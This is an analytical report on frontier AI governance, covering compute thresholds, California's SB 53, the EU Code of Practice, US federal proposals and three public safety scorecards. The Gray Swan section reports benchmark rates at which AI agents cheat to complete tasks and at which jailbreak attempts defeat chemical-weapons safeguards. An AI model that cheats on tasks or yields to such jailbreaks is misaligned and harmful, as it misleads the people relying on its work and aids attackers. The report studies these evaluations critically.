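*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that a federal blueprint from OpenAI would give agencies six months to produce levels for abilities that nobody knows how to measure well. The blueprint relies on severe-risk evaluations, measures of loss of control and certified assessors, none of which exist yet, and developing them will take years.

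The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining harms and acceptable risks first on its list of ten gaps in regulation. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a Chinese standards committee, nonetheless has an appendix of principles for grading AI risks.

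Agencies could probably publish a rough scale in six months and improve it later. Even a rough scale would help them decide which models need a closer look, as long as developers can't treat a low level as permission to skip their own tests. Like any bounded claim, a level would need a date and a model version.

Existing laws mostly avoid the problem by counting the computing operations used to train a model. California's main threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. Companies can count operations much more easily than they can measure danger, but the count is a poor guide to what a model can do, because training methods improve. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would, two years later, take

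10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

It would have the same abilities but drop below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's in a little over two years. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold, which partly solves the problem but requires an official to judge the model's abilities.

### California's published frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed the computing threshold. Such a developer must publish a framework explaining how it judges its safeguards and how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, using thresholds it chooses itself. The law treats a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

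When releasing a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The resulting disclosures identify the model version and some conditions of use, but the rules don't require an error rate, a confidence level or an expiry date. A developer could comply without publishing anything about mistakes in discharge letters, because those mistakes fall far below the law's definition of a catastrophe.

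The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. These penalties could unintentionally encourage vague claims. A cautious lawyer might prefer "we take a layered approach to safety" to "our filters cover all traffic" because the second is easier to prove false. The law reduces this problem by protecting statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Requiring developers to specify what their filters cover would reduce it further.

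Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. That is a fair criticism of SB 53, since a developer with low standards can comply by publishing and following them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law.

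### The EU's model reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a model report before putting a model on the European market.

The report must describe the model and its expected uses, then justify the conclusion that its systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list validity conditions, meaning the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. SB 53 has no requirement this explicit. The validity conditions also create a duty to revise the report. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to consider updating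 the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise a report if further training or new integrations increase the risk.

The Code keeps a role for ratings, because it also requires each developer to define measurable tiers of risk. But developers write those tiers themselves, and a well-organized document is not evidence that the tiers are strict enough. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53, includes risk tiers, but METR warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

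Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the enforcement team has only 36 people. If twelve developers each sent two reports a year as long as Anthropic's August Risk Report, the team would have almost 4,500 pages to read each year, besides any testing of its own. The public can't help with this reading, because developers publish only summaries.

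### Other proposals in Washington

The Center for Democracy and Technology surveys American proposals from legislators, the White House and the industry. The proposals differ mainly in who decides what counts as safe enough.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, comes closest to combining ratings with documented reasoning. Capitol Releases' *What They’re Saying* describes a tiered system in which the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official at the Commerce Department. A developer's tier would determine whether it has to produce a safety argument, which auditors would then examine. The draft from the Office of Rep. Trahan defines a catastrophe using the same figures as California, harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but developers would have to report incidents well below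 that threshold. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier draft. Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies.

Senators have discussed a looser standard, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This standard could adapt to new dangers without a new scale, but developers would struggle to know in advance what proof is enough. Senator Maria Cantwell prefers mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to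 regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

The White House has a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber abilities. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a plan for agencies to test these models against classified benchmarks before wider release. There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since they could help attackers, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration hadn't released even the framework it had finalised in August. If a vendor advertised that its model had "completed White House testing", a hospital couldn't find out what the testers looked for or what result would have worried them. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes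 outputs purely on "institutional faith", and the same objection applies to relying on a secret test.

### Three public scorecards

Buyers who can't wait for Congress can consult public scorecards, which grade companies or models on a common scale that the developers didn't write.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Independent experts graded each area, and the Institute averaged their grades. The best overall grade was C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

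An average can hide a grade like that. Suppose a company gets B− (2.7 points) in five areas and D (1 point) in the sixth. Its average is

(5 × 2.7 + 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.4

which is about a C+. A weakest-stage rule like the one in Carnegie Mellon's prototype would have given it a D. The index is useful for comparing how companies behave, but a reader can't infer from a C+ that a company's latest model is safer than a rival's, because the experts graded the company. The Institute also signed the September letter to the Senate, so it has a position on what the grades should lead to.

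The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker tests models directly on 17 benchmarks, with a separate published result for each. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A reader can't treat 0.8% as the chance that Astra will cheat on a particular job. A model would get the same average if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheated in every run of two scenarios and in none of the others. A hospital whose work resembled one of those two would see much more cheating than the average suggests. The largest differences are still informative. To reach 62.8%, Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, so its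 result can't come from a few unlucky choices of scenario.

Gray Swan also measures the chance that one attempt to break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons will succeed. The figure is 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers can ban suspicious accounts. Still, a low rate for one attempt doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will probably fail. The rate also doesn't measure the chance that someone will build a weapon, which requires much more than a chatbot's answer.

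MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on a five-point scale from "Poor" to "Excellent" in its AILuminate benchmark. The first full version, from December 2024, uses 12,000 hidden prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Other AI models judge whether each response breaks the rules. "Excellent" requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses, but the other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from small open-weight models. A system graded "Good" has between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference.

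If the reference broke the rules on 2% of 12,000 prompts, a chatbot graded "Good" could give 120 to 360 bad responses to the same prompts. The grade compares a chatbot with the reference, so "Good" does not mean it rarely causes harm. The grade would also be out of date if the reference systems fell behind the rest of the market.

MLCommons warned that even an excellent result on an earlier prototype would show only that the tests had found no critical weakness. A bad result is more informative, because the testers have seen the failures. A hospital choosing among forty products could reasonably rule out those rated "Poor". It would then have to ask the remaining vendors how often their products make serious errors in discharge letters, because none of the three scorecards measures this.
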